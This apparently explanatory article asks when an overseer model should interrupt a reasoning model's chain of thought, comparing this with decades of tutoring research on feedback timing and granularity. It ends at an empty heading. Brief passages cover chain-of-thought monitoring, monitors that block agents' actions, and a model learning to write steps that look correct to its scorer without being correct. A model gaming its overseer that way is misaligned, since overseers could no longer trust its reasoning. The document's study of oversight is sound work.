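# When an overseer model should interrupt an AI's chain of reasoning

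## What does it mean to interrupt a model's reasoning, and why look to tutoring?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a paper on the American law school entrance test, traces this ability to reinforcement learning, which is training that uses rewards to make successful attempts more likely.

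Since the chain is text, an overseer can read it as it appears. The overseer can be a person, but a chain may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models write), so it is often a second model. It is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), gives the purpose as blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered version: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally human staff.

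A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can detect the model's behaviour from its visible reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go undetected and that developers' later design choices could make this monitoring impossible.

An interruption is anything the overseer does that changes a chain of thought before it is finished. The overseer could step in at the first sign of an error, wait a while, or let the model finish and judge only the result. Tutors make the same choice with their pupils, and researchers have studied it for decades.

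### A chain with a mistake in it

Take a school that buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, throws away 6 broken ones and shares the rest equally among 7 pupils, each of whom already has 3 pencils. How many does each pupil have now? A model writes:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 pencils.
2. 48 − 6 = 42 usable pencils.
3. 42 ÷ 7 = 7 new pencils for each pupil.
4. 7 + 3 = 10 pencils.

It answers 10. The third step is wrong, because 42 ÷ 7 is 6, and the right answer is 9.

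Outcome supervision judges or rewards only the final answer, so it marks the 10 as wrong without showing where the error is. Process supervision judges or rewards the individual steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect. By that rule step 4 is also incorrect, even though 7 + 3 does equal 10, because the label applies to the reasoning up to that point.

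Outcome supervision takes less work because the checker needs only the final answer, but it misses errors that cancel out. If the model had slipped again in step 4 and written 7 + 3 = 9, it would have earned full marks. Uesato and colleagues measured how often right answers came with faulty reasoning on grade-school word problems. The two approaches led to similar rates of wrong final answers. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% had at least one faulty step for the best model trained purely on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These rates are noisy because they come from human ratings of 200 problems per model, but the gap is wide.

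Because human marking of reasoning steps is slow, developers can use a process reward model instead, a model trained to score individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained with process supervision clearly beat those trained on outcomes. Arithmetic is an easier case, though, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether gains from step-by-step marking in mathematics carry over to medicine or law, where people often disagree about what counts as an error.

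### Waiting or intervening

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, put the overseer's choice in formal terms for Int-Bench, a test in which one model plays teacher to another. Call the full reasoning t = (t(1), t(2), …, t(T)). After step k the overseer has read only the prefix t(1..k), the part written so far. Its policy π turns that prefix into an action and, where needed, a message:

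π(t(1..k)) = (a(k), m(k)), where a(k) is either "wait" or "intervene".

If the overseer waits, it gets the next step of reasoning. If it intervenes, its message m(k) goes into the chain directly after the prefix, and the reasoning model continues from there. A step can be any unit of text; the teachers in Int-Bench received the reasoning 50 characters at a time.

In the pencil problem, the chain has no error at k = 1 or k = 2. An error appears at k = 3, but the later steps are still unwritten. The model might write step 4 as above and answer 10. It might also write "check: 7 × 7 = 49, which is more than 42, so it must be 6" and reach 9 on its own. In that second case, interrupting at k = 3 would have been a false alarm, meaning an interruption of a chain that would have ended well without it, even though the mistake was real. An overseer that is excellent at spotting errors can therefore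 be poor at deciding when to interrupt, because that decision depends on steps the model has not yet written.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, formalise what happens afterwards. The model M receives the question q, its own reasoning r up to the cut point X, and the inserted text i. It then produces the rest of the reasoning and an answer:

M(q, r(up to X), i) → (r′, a′).

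They measure the probability that a′ is correct for a given X and i. The useful comparison is with the model's chance of being right if left alone, because an interruption that leads to a correct answer doesn't improve accuracy if the model would have answered correctly anyway.

Interruptions also differ in how much they leave to the reasoning model. From mildest to strongest, after step 3:

| Form | What the overseer inserts | What remains for the reasoning model |
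|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Possible error." | Finding the error, if there is one, and repairing it |
| Reminder | "Consider whether the division in step 3 is right." | Judging whether the doubt is justified, and acting on it |
| Correction | "42 ÷ 7 is 6, not 7." | Continuing from the repaired step |
| Takeover | An end to the reasoning, or a fixed text that dictates how it continues | Little more than wording the answer |

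The largest step is the last one, from a reminder to a takeover. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast monitoring model to check the reasoning about every 256 tokens. The first evidence of a problem triggers a reminder, and a takeover follows only if the behaviour persists. The reminder comes first because the reasoning model can dismiss one it did not need. It cannot undo a takeover, so a mistaken takeover leads directly to a wrong answer or an unwarranted refusal.

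Access also limits who can interrupt. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers developers a mode that returns the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI gives them only summaries. Google shows the full thinking in its web console but not through its programming interface. Interrupting requires more access than reading. Wu and colleagues could not run their tests on closed models because the companies' interfaces did not support interrupting the reasoning midway. For now, this kind of overseer is available mainly to the companies themselves and to people who run models with downloadable weights.

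### Training and run time

An overseer's verdict can do two different jobs, and discussions of feedback for AI often run them together.

In training, feedback changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reasoning model as a policy π(a | h), which gives the probability of the next action a (a token, a proof step, a tool call) given the history h of the reasoning so far. The model writes a chain, a verifier scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful chains more likely. If the only reward comes at the end, it is the only feedback on every token in the chain. The penalty for answering 10 then falls on the two correct steps as well as on the bad division. A verdict on step 3 would identify the division as the error. Both kinds of feedback change the weights the model uses on the next problem.

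A model's weights stay fixed at run time. If an overseer writes "42 ÷ 7 is 6" into the chain, the model will probably answer 9, but in a fresh conversation it is as likely to get another division wrong as it was before. The correction can help a little with other problems, but only while it stays in the text the model reads. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, count this "in-context learning" among the ways feedback reaches a model.

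Tutoring research mostly studies lasting learning, meaning what students can do later, on new problems, without the tutor. For a model, that corresponds to training. If students turned out to remember more when a teacher delays correction, that would be a reason to test delayed feedback in training, but not to leave a wrong step uncorrected at run time, when the model retains nothing from working through the error. The case for waiting at run time has to rest on other grounds, such as the chance that the model will correct the error itself or the damage that a clumsy interruption can do.

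### Who has made the comparison with teaching

Designers of software tutors have long had to choose when to wait and when to intervene. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes an intelligent tutoring system as two loops. The outer loop picks a task, and the inner loop follows the student through the steps of that task, giving feedback and hints. Systems differ in when the inner loop gives feedback. Andes, a physics tutor, colours each step green or red as soon as the student enters it. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, waits until the student presses a button. Hints usually start with a pointer to the relevant part of the problem and end with the step itself, much like the progression from reminder to correction.

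Most work that joins tutoring research to language models is about models that teach people, such as *Enhancing LLM-Based Feedback* (Stamper, Xiao and Hou, 2024). Two works instead treat the machine as the pupil.

VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies of one-to-one tutoring for a meeting on how people might teach robots and software agents, and vice versa. The tutors were good at noticing errors but poor at diagnosing them. In one study, they followed up 95% of the errors that students had not caught at once. In another, they acknowledged errors directly only 24% of the time, and otherwise used pauses, prompts and questions that left the student room to find the fault. They corrected obvious slips plainly and responded more indirectly to likely misunderstandings. They rarely let a mistake stand so that the student could practise finding it, though people often assume that tutors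 do this.

VanLehn drew practical advice from this for bot designers. A bot can expect a human tutor to react to nearly every error, but it may fail to recognise a polite pause as criticism. It should also be able to invent its own test cases, because the tutor is unlikely to explain why it went wrong. VanLehn's chapter dismissed "a school for bots with homework assignments" as highly unlikely, but large sets of exercises with known answers are now a standard way to train reasoning models. A bigger reservation is that most of the studies are descriptive. They show that tutors step in early and gently, but not that this works best.

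Borges and colleagues proposed a framework for feedback to language models based on education research. It has four parts (feedback, errors, learner and task) and treats timing as one of the properties of feedback. From the education literature they took the suggestions that delayed feedback suits complex tasks and learners who can spot and fix their own mistakes. They also proposed a training method that uses delay, in which the model reflects on its answer before it gets any feedback, then gets feedback on both the answer and the reflection. Each problem would therefore also teach the model about its skill at checking itself. They did not test this method, and they said that the effect of timing on language models still needed testing. They judged the models of the day incapable of the higher levels of self-monitoring that some theories of feedback assume. Reasoning models, which backtrack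 and question their own steps, have since weakened that objection.

### Where students and models differ

A researcher can return a model to an earlier point in its reasoning and let it continue from there, which is impossible with a child. Wu and colleagues did this by cutting the same chains of thought at several points, from 10% to 90% of their length. A tutoring experiment has to compare groups of students and hope they are alike, whereas a researcher with a model can run the same problem with and without the interruption, repeating both runs to average out chance. An overseer can also copy and resample the model's reasoning, which a tutor can't do with a student's. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions to each problem and selected the best. An overseer that rejects step 3 could go back to step 2 and have the model write the next line again, without sending it a message.

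Feedback for a model doesn't need to account for fatigue or pride, so Borges and colleagues left emotion, motivation and the learner's sense of control out of their framework. The literature VanLehn reviewed has two explanations for tutors' indirectness: it lets students save face, and it gives them practice in correcting themselves. Saving face has no obvious counterpart in a model, but practice in self-correction still matters in training.

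Even so, models can react badly to an interruption. When Wu and colleagues forced them to stop early, some kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer. When told to hurry, some stopped reasoning at once and answered wrongly. When a change to the task arrived late in the chain, accuracy fell by as much as 60%. These interruptions imitated impatient users and changing instructions, not an overseer pointing out a mistake, so the numbers do not apply directly to oversight. But they are enough to show that we can't assume inserting text into a chain is harmless.

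A deeper difference is that developers may train a model on its overseer's verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says one reason the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from final results alone is that a model rewarded for each step can learn to write steps that look correct to the scorer but are not. The book also argues that rewarding every step would have kept the model from learning to correct itself, though it offers this explanation without testing it. Students game their tutors too, and VanLehn mentions some who guess until the software accepts a step or click through the hints to reach the answer. But students do this only now and then, while training reinforces whatever earns reward over a vast number of attempts. The overseer may then be unable to rely on the model's written steps to judge its reasoning.

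A tutoring system sees the steps a student enters but not the thinking behind them. An overseer reading a chain of thought is in a similar position, because the model produces that text too, and it need not match the computation inside. The overseer can still get useful warnings from text that isn't a transcript of the model's thinking. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being shown to be faithful. In one of its case studies, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed under the influence of a hint, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change.

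### What the overseer has to weigh

Whether to wait or intervene depends on three things. The first is how much harm an early interruption prevents, which is small for a wrong number of pencils and large for an agent about to delete a company's records. The second is the model's ability to find its own errors, which feedback in training may strengthen or weaken. The third is the downside of oversight, which uses computation, adds delay, and spoils some good chains of reasoning through false alarms.

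Designers of tutoring software have tried to put such considerations on a single scale. VanLehn describes DT Tutor, a program that predicts how the student might respond to each action it could take, including the chances of learning, frustration and a correct next step. It multiplies the value of each predicted result by its probability, adds these up and takes the action with the highest total. This method needs a lot of data about real students. Sherlock, which trained technicians to repair aircraft electronics, used a much simpler rule. It interrupted immediately if a step would seriously harm the trainee or the equipment, and otherwise saved its comments until the trainee had finished the problem.

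## Do students learn more when errors are corrected at once or later?

Immediate correction usually gets students through practice faster, but it is less clear whether they know more afterwards. Some small experiments favour delay, others show no difference, and by far the largest experiment found an effect of almost exactly zero.

In most of these experiments, students practise with one kind of feedback and then take a test without it. The test therefore measures lasting learning, which corresponds to training in a model.

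### Four versions of a programming tutor

In the 1980s, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University built the LISP Tutor, software that taught the programming language LISP. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes how it worked. The software held a set of if–then rules that could solve each exercise in the ways its designers expected of a student. As the student typed, it checked each new symbol against these rules and did not interrupt as long as the code could still lead to one of those solutions. At the first symbol that didn't fit, it displayed an error message and the student had to try again. If the student made the same type of error three times, or two errors that the software did not recognise, it supplied the next correct step with an explanation.

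The designers had a theoretical reason for correcting errors so quickly. Under ACT*, Anderson's theory of how people acquire skills, a student forms a new rule from the memory of working through a problem. The longer an error stands, the longer the stretch of work the student has to piece together before forming a correct rule.

Corbett and Anderson tested this idea by building three more versions of the tutor. In the error-flagging version, wrong code turned bold as soon as the student typed it, but the student could fix it, ask for an explanation or carry on. The on-demand version did nothing until the student asked for a check, and then pointed out the first error. The third version gave no feedback, but students could still run their code to see what happened.

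In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) compared the four versions in a study of 55 students over the first two lessons of a course. They then ran a five-lesson comparison, reported by Anderson and colleagues, that went from the basics to recursion (functions that call themselves).

| Version | What happened after an error | Test score, two lessons | Test score, five lessons |
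|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | A message appeared and the student had to correct the error | 55% | 55% |
| Error flagging | The wrong code turned bold and the student could carry on | 75% | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | Nothing, until the student asked for a check | 75% | 58% |
| No feedback | No advice at any point | 70% | 43% |

Over five lessons, the three groups with feedback did about equally well on the test, and the group without it did clearly worse. The groups differed much more in practice time. Students without feedback took about three times as long to do the exercises as students with immediate feedback, and the other two groups fell in between.

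Timing probably has little to do with the low score of the group without feedback. Those students failed to solve 25% of the exercises, whereas everyone else had to reach a working solution before moving on. They also scored nearly 25% lower than the others on the test. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits Anderson and colleagues' conclusion that test scores depend mainly on which exercises a student has solved and understood.

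The two-lesson study supports this reading. Its exercises were easier, most students could finish them without help, and anyone who gave up saw a correct solution. The group without feedback did not fall behind. The 20-point gap in favor of error flagging over immediate feedback was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against immediate correction. Dropouts and absences had also left the groups poorly matched, and the gap narrowed when Corbett and Anderson adjusted for ability.

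Their records of individual steps also show that performance during practice can be misleading. When a rule first came up, students with immediate feedback applied it correctly 83% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% in the other groups. They also took longer over a correct step, at 18.9 seconds compared with 11.5 to 15.7. By the fifth use of a rule, they were still more accurate and slower. Corbett and Anderson suggest that these students were being careful because the software reacted so strongly to each mistake. Their test scores did not indicate that they had learned the rules better.

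Test scores rose more steeply with general ability among students who had less help. The slope was almost twice as steep without feedback as with immediate feedback. Weaker students may therefore gain the most from step-by-step correction, which would fit Borges and colleagues' suggestion that delayed correction suits learners who can find their own mistakes. This evidence is only tentative, though, because each version had about 14 students.

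Few students used the control that the newer versions gave them. In the five-lesson study, students fixed flagged errors immediately 80% of the time, although they were free to wait. With feedback on demand, they completed a full draft before asking for a check in 90% of exercises. In the shorter study, only 3 of the 11 students with that version ever asked for a check. A learner who has not noticed an error has no particular reason to ask about it, so a system that waits for requests will miss many errors.

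By 1995, Anderson's group had dropped its theoretical argument for immediate feedback. In their revised theory, ACT-R, students learn by examining the finished solution. That solution must contain the correct steps, but how much time passed between them no longer matters. LISP students always end with a working program on the screen to study, whichever version of the tutor they used. Anderson and colleagues still recommended immediate feedback because it reduces the time students spend stuck in errors and makes their work easier for the software to interpret.

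The results were similar when the content of the messages varied. Students corrected an error at the first attempt 65% of the time when the tutor explained it, and 38% of the time when the tutor only marked it. But the two groups scored 90% and 91% on a quiz straight afterwards, and 76% and 80% on the final exam. Neither difference was significant.

A colleague, McKendree, did find a lasting benefit in geometry after rewriting the messages to suit each problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest that explanations only saved the LISP students time because those students worked through enough problems to reach a high standard either way. They think better messages raised the standard the geometry students reached because those students had a fixed number of problems.

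### Three experiments that favoured delay, or nearly

Schooler and Anderson, in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback* (1990), reached a less favorable conclusion about the tutor's standard method. They taught a simplified part of LISP to people at Carnegie Mellon who had never used it. On the first day, some participants got feedback at the first wrong symbol, and others only after completing a whole expression. On the second day, everyone solved new problems without feedback from the tutor.

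| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in each subgroup | 7 to 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Test errors after immediate feedback | 21 | 45.3 | 34 |
| Test errors after delayed feedback | 23 | 22.0 | 18 |
| Test errors participants corrected themselves, after immediate feedback | 13% | 30% | 14% |
| Test errors participants corrected themselves, after delayed feedback | 17% | 45% | 34% |

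In the first experiment, immediate feedback cut practice time by about 40% and had no visible drawback on the second day. In the second experiment, it cut practice time by 18%, which was not statistically significant. Participants who had received immediate feedback then made twice as many errors on the test as those who had received delayed feedback, and they took longer to finish it (1,727 seconds against 1,156).

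Schooler and Anderson had changed the software between the two experiments because they thought the first version had not tested delayed feedback fairly. In that version, feedback appeared as soon as an expression was complete, so participants had no chance to check their work. Errors were also tedious to fix, because deleting a function deleted everything inside it. During practice, participants with delayed feedback corrected only 7% of their errors before the tutor responded. In the second version, they pressed a key when they were satisfied with their answer, and they could replace a function without retyping its contents. They corrected 37% of their errors unaided.

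This is a plausible reason for the disagreement, since delay can hardly teach people to find their own errors if they lack the time and tools. To check it, Schooler and Anderson rebuilt both versions in the same program for the third experiment and trained people on each. This time delay gave better results even with the awkward original version. Differences in the software therefore cannot fully explain why the first experiment found no effect, and chance is a serious possibility with groups this small.

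Small groups are a problem throughout. The second experiment compared two groups of 16. The third had eight subgroups of four, and Schooler and Anderson dropped one very slow participant from the analysis. The difference in test errors was statistically significant in both experiments. The difference in self-correction was significant only in the third, and it was absent among participants who both trained and took the test on the improved version, where self-correction was 18% with either kind of feedback.

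On the test, the delayed group also spent longer before making their first move (425 seconds in total, against 345) and made somewhat fewer mistakes on it. Schooler and Anderson took this to mean that these students were planning more.

They also recorded a participant, RM, thinking aloud while using immediate feedback. RM wanted the second element of a list and correctly planned to take the tail of the list (everything after the first element), then the head of what was left. But RM typed "tail" first. LISP evaluates expressions from the inside out, so the last operation has to be written first. The tutor responded that "head" was required. RM typed it without understanding why and lost track of the plan. When the tutor later called for "tail", RM no longer recognised it as part of the original plan and typed it only because the tutor required it.

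All of those corrections were accurate, but the tutor had identified only which symbol was wrong, not RM's misunderstanding of the order of operations. RM did pause at the end, work out why the solution was right, and solve later problems of the same kind without error. But as Schooler and Anderson point out, RM could just as easily have finished the problem by following instructions.

One explanation for the disruption is that dealing with a message takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and can push out the plan. This may not apply to a reasoning model, because its earlier plan stays in the text it reads. It is easier to imagine a model complying without understanding, especially if it has learned to treat an overseer's messages as instructions.

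### The guidance hypothesis

Schooler and Anderson's other explanation comes from research on movement. In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what researchers now call the guidance hypothesis. Feedback steers a learner towards the right action, which improves performance while the feedback lasts. But a learner who can rely on feedback has less need to develop other skills, such as noticing errors, and will lack those skills when the feedback stops.

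Schmidt, Young and colleagues tested this in 1989 with a simple timed movement. Some people found out how far off they were after every attempt, while others got a summary after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. During practice, people generally did worse the longer they waited for a summary. The order reversed on a later test without feedback, where those who had waited for 15 attempts did best, so judging the schedules by practice alone would have favored the wrong one.

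However, a summary both delays feedback and lets people see a pattern across many attempts, which might discourage them from overreacting to each one. The tasks also differ, because each attempt at a short movement is over before any feedback can arrive, while a LISP student who makes an error still has the rest of the program to write.

Lewis and Anderson had already found something similar in a problem-solving task. As Schooler and Anderson describe it, participants played an adventure game and received feedback on their moves either immediately or after a delay. Those who received immediate feedback were more likely to choose suitable moves, while those who received it later were better at detecting errors. Which group learned more therefore depended on the skill tested.

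The game also differed from LISP programming in that players never saw the whole correct solution laid out. They had to connect a sequence of moves in memory, whereas a LISP student could study the finished program. This difference may explain why immediate feedback was better for choosing moves.

In the two-lesson LISP study, Corbett and Anderson found that students who got immediate feedback judged their own progress better than students who got none. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance hypothesis, which holds that constant feedback leaves people poor at monitoring themselves. Before the test, students rated how well they had learned the material on a scale from 1 to 7. The group without feedback gave the highest average rating, 5.8, but individual ratings had little relation to test scores. In the group with immediate feedback, students who gave higher ratings had generally learned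 more. That group also rated the exercises as the hardest, apparently because the software kept drawing attention to their mistakes.

The two findings can both be true. Frequent correction may help students judge roughly how well they have learned a topic without giving them practice at spotting the faulty line in a program.

### Is timing the wrong thing to vary?

People who favour delay generally argue that immediate feedback denies students practice in finding errors and learning from them. Mathan and Koedinger, in *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (2005), think this reasoning is flawed and that designers should focus less on when feedback arrives and more on the "model of desired performance", the standard a tutor uses to decide what counts as going wrong.

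The LISP Tutor measured students against an expert who goes straight to the solution, so any departure had to be corrected. Mathan and Koedinger propose a different standard, the "intelligent novice", a competent beginner who makes some reasonable errors, notices that something is wrong and fixes them. A tutor built on this standard allows reasonable errors and helps students find and fix them.

They tried this with a tutor for spreadsheet formulas. For an example of the errors involved, suppose a column of prices starts in cell A2 and the tax rate is in B1. The formula =A2*B1 gives the right tax for the first price, but when the student copies it one row down, the spreadsheet changes it to =A3*B2, and B2 doesn't contain the tax rate. The student should have written B$1, which keeps the row fixed.

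A tutor modeled on expert performance flags the error in the first formula immediately. The intelligent-novice tutor lets the student copy the formula and see the strange results. If the student tries to move on without dealing with the problem, the tutor guides the student through finding the cause and repairing it. Students who used this version understood the principles more deeply, and retained their skills and transferred them to new problems better, than those who used the expert version.

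The intelligent-novice tutor tells students about an error later than an expert-based tutor does, but it doesn't wait a fixed time. It responds when the student fails to do something a competent beginner would do. Because this tutor both let students see the consequences of an error and coached them in finding the cause, we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

The idea applies easily to an overseer. In the pencil problem, an overseer whose standard was perfect reasoning would interrupt at the wrong division. If its standard were competent reasoning, it would let the model check the division, and would interrupt if the model moved on to its answer without checking.

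### Why a delay of days is different

The experiments described so far each used one academic subject or one laboratory task, often with a few dozen people. *ManyClasses*, a project led from Indiana University, tested whether feedback timing matters across ordinary college teaching. Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021) reports that the project included more than 2,081 students in 38 courses, across 17 disciplines and 15 campuses. Students received feedback on their assignments either immediately or a few days later, and the researchers compared how they did on later assessments in the same class.

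*ManyClasses 1* (2021) found that timing made almost no difference overall, with an estimated effect of 0.002 (95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The researchers had named in advance 40 characteristics of classes and students that might change the effect, and none credibly did. They saw hints that delay might help a little in some kinds of classes, but the study included too few of those to be sure.

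*ManyClasses* is much stronger evidence than a comparison of 16 people with 16 others, but it did not test anything like a tutor that interrupts at the first wrong symbol. Even in its immediate condition, students got feedback only after handing in their work. Schooler and Anderson's experiments classed feedback after a complete answer as delayed, so by their definition both conditions in *ManyClasses* were delayed.

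Delaying correction by seconds or minutes within a problem also works differently from delaying it until after an assignment. During the problem, the error affects the next steps, but the student can still find and repair it. After the assignment, it is too late to save the work. According to a Campus Technology podcast (2021), waiting a few days gives students an extra opportunity to process the concepts. That is closer to a second study session than to practice in catching one's own mistakes.

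These results are harder to compare because researchers use the same words for both. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Immediate text-based feedback timing on foreign language online assignments*, note that studies disagree on what "immediate feedback" means. *ManyClasses* is evidence about how soon an overseer should deliver a verdict on a finished chain of thought, but not about whether it should interrupt an unfinished one.

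Giving a wrong answer first usually helps people remember the right one, as long as they are then corrected, according to studies summarised by Metcalfe and colleagues (2024). This weakens one argument for stepping in at the first slip, which is that students will remember the wrong answers they write, as teachers have sometimes worried. It doesn't support leaving errors uncorrected. The studies also tested memory for a correct answer, which is simpler than working through a proof or program where one mistake leads to others.

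### What human tutors do

Merrill, Reiser and colleagues, who compared human tutors with tutoring software in the 1990s, found that the human tutors timed their corrections according to the likely consequences of an error. They tended to let students repair mistakes with minor consequences, but stepped in quickly when a mistake could send the student a long way in the wrong direction. The tutor is weighing what the student could learn from the repair against the time and confusion that the error could cause.

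That is compatible with the high rate of intervention VanLehn reported in his earlier review of tutoring. The tutor gives the student a moment to notice the error and responds if the student doesn't. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, illustrate this with a short made-up dialogue based on real ones. A student simplifies 7 − 2x to 5x. The tutor says only "Umm…", and the student remarks that the result looks funny. When the student makes no progress after another pause, the tutor asks the student to work out 7 − 2x when x is 3, which reveals the mistake. Later the student gets a sign wrong and corrects it after a reminder to check the signs.

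The tutor in this example reacts immediately but reveals the answer slowly. Experiments that compare "immediate" and "delayed" feedback often vary the timing of the reaction and the answer together, because the same message points out the error and explains how to fix it.

Some expert tutors delay feedback on purpose. VanLehn and colleagues mention two heart physiology tutors, Rovick and Michael, who often saved their comments for a quiet period in the problem but returned to immediate feedback when a student seemed to be in trouble.

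VanLehn and colleagues wanted to know which moments in tutoring lead to learning. They analysed about 125 hours of sessions in which two experienced tutors helped 42 university students with physics problems. They divided the conversations into learning opportunities, each a stretch in which tutor and student applied or discussed one principle, such as that a taut string pulls on whatever it is attached to. They then used tests to infer which principles each student had learned, so they could look back at what had happened when each principle came up.

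The clearest difference was whether the student had reached an impasse, meaning an error or a point where they got stuck. Students seldom learned the principle without one, however the tutor explained it. After an impasse, an explanation sometimes worked, and the kind that worked varied from principle to principle. *What Makes a Tutorial Event Effective?*, an earlier report on the same sessions, reports that for some pieces of knowledge the tutor had to say why the student's error was wrong before anything else would help. It also warns that too much help can prevent learning, a problem that education researchers discuss as the assistance dilemma.

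These observations come from ordinary tutoring, where nobody assigned students at random to get stuck, so an impasse may partly reflect a student's readiness to learn the principle or greater effort. The students had also covered the material in class, so beginners who know almost nothing might respond differently.

Immediate feedback can also produce an impasse, so even if impasses help, a tutor need not wait for students to get into difficulty. LearnLab, a research centre that studies learning, gives the example of software that marks a step as wrong when the student does not know how to fix it. The student then has a reason to look for the missing knowledge. RM's tutor took that reason away by naming the required function, so RM could get past each error without working out what had gone wrong.

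## How large a piece of reasoning should be checked at a time?

Granularity is the size of the piece of reasoning checked at one time. A tutor can check a whole answer, each step, or the thinking behind each step. Checking steps seems to work better than checking only answers, and checking the thinking behind each step usually adds little. Experiments on language models show roughly the same pattern, but the best granularity depends on how strong the model is.

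### Answers, steps and substeps

*Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011) reviews experiments on tutoring, including intelligent tutoring systems (ITS), and sorts them by granularity. In answer-based tutoring, students work on paper, enter a final answer and get feedback on it. In step-based tutoring, they get feedback and hints on each step they would normally write down, such as an equation. In substep-based tutoring, they also discuss the reasoning that leads to a step, usually in typed dialogue. Human tutors can work at any level of detail.

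In the pencil problem, an answer-based tutor would mark the 10 as wrong, and a step-based tutor would mark "42 ÷ 7 = 7". A substep-based tutor might ask which number times 7 makes 42.

VanLehn measures granularity by the number of inferences a student makes between one chance for feedback and the next. Fewer inferences could reasonably be expected to work better, because a student who learns only that the answer is wrong has to search a long chain for the mistake. A shorter chain leaves fewer steps to check, and a single hint is more likely to get the student to the next checkpoint.

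The review compares kinds of tutoring by effect size, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary).

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average effect size | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based over no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based over no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based over no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
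| Human over no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based over answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based over step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human over step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human over substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

VanLehn calls this pattern the interaction plateau. Learning improves as tutoring moves from answers to steps, then levels off. Human tutors did about as well as step-based software, although many people had expected them to do far better. In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom had reported gains of two standard deviations from expert tutoring, but his tutors also required students to meet a higher standard before moving on.

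The plateau has better support than the rise before it. Only two experiments directly compared step-based with answer-based tutoring. The rest of the evidence for the rise comes from separate sets of studies, each with its own students and tests, and such indirect comparisons can mislead. For example, they suggest that substep tutoring (0.40) is much less effective than step-based tutoring (0.76), but substep tutoring did slightly better when researchers compared the two directly.

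LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* offers an explanation for the levelling off. Good teachers place steps close enough together that most students can eventually work out how to get from one to the next. Once students can do that, questions about the reasoning in between add nothing. The explanation applies only to multi-step tasks, and only when every group learns the same content.

Matching the content of the dialogue and the text matters because a tutor who talks more may also cover more material. Researchers tested a version of the physics tutor Andes that replaced its written explanations of about 300 words with dialogue. The dialogue seemed better in the first study, but that study had not properly matched the content. Three later studies, with 26, 21 and 12 students, found no advantage, and in one the students who read the text did slightly better.

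### Seven experiments in physics

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) tested the same idea more thoroughly. Students answered questions such as whether a light car or a massive truck experiences the greater force in a head-on collision. Each wrote a short explanation, got help with it and then studied a model answer. In the main comparisons, the help came from a human tutor, one of two dialogue programs, or short prepared texts that covered the same points. LearnLab counts the texts as step-based tutoring, because they supplied missing steps without drawing the reasoning out of the student.

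| Experiment | Students | Level of the material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Had taken college physics | Suited to them | Dialogue and texts tied |
| 2 | Had taken college physics | Unclear | Dialogue beat a textbook, which did no better than no instruction |
| 4 | Had not taken college physics | Too advanced | Human tutoring beat the texts |
| 5 | Had not taken college physics | Too advanced, but shorter | No overall difference, though human tutoring helped students with low initial scores |
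| 6 and 7 | Had not taken college physics | Suited to them | Dialogue and texts tied on almost every measure |

In the fourth experiment, typed tutoring outperformed the texts by 0.80 standard deviations and spoken tutoring did so by 1.64. VanLehn and colleagues explain the overall pattern with the "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a student can manage only with help. Dialogue helped a lot when the material fell within that range, but made no difference when students could follow the material alone.

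The human tutors may also have taught beginners some background that the texts took for granted, such as how to separate horizontal from vertical motion, so some of the benefit may have come from extra content. The groups were also small, with 14 students completing the spoken tutoring and 20 the typed tutoring. Even so, an overseer might reasonably check in more detail when a problem is near the limit of the reasoning model's ability.

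### When is finer tutoring worth it?

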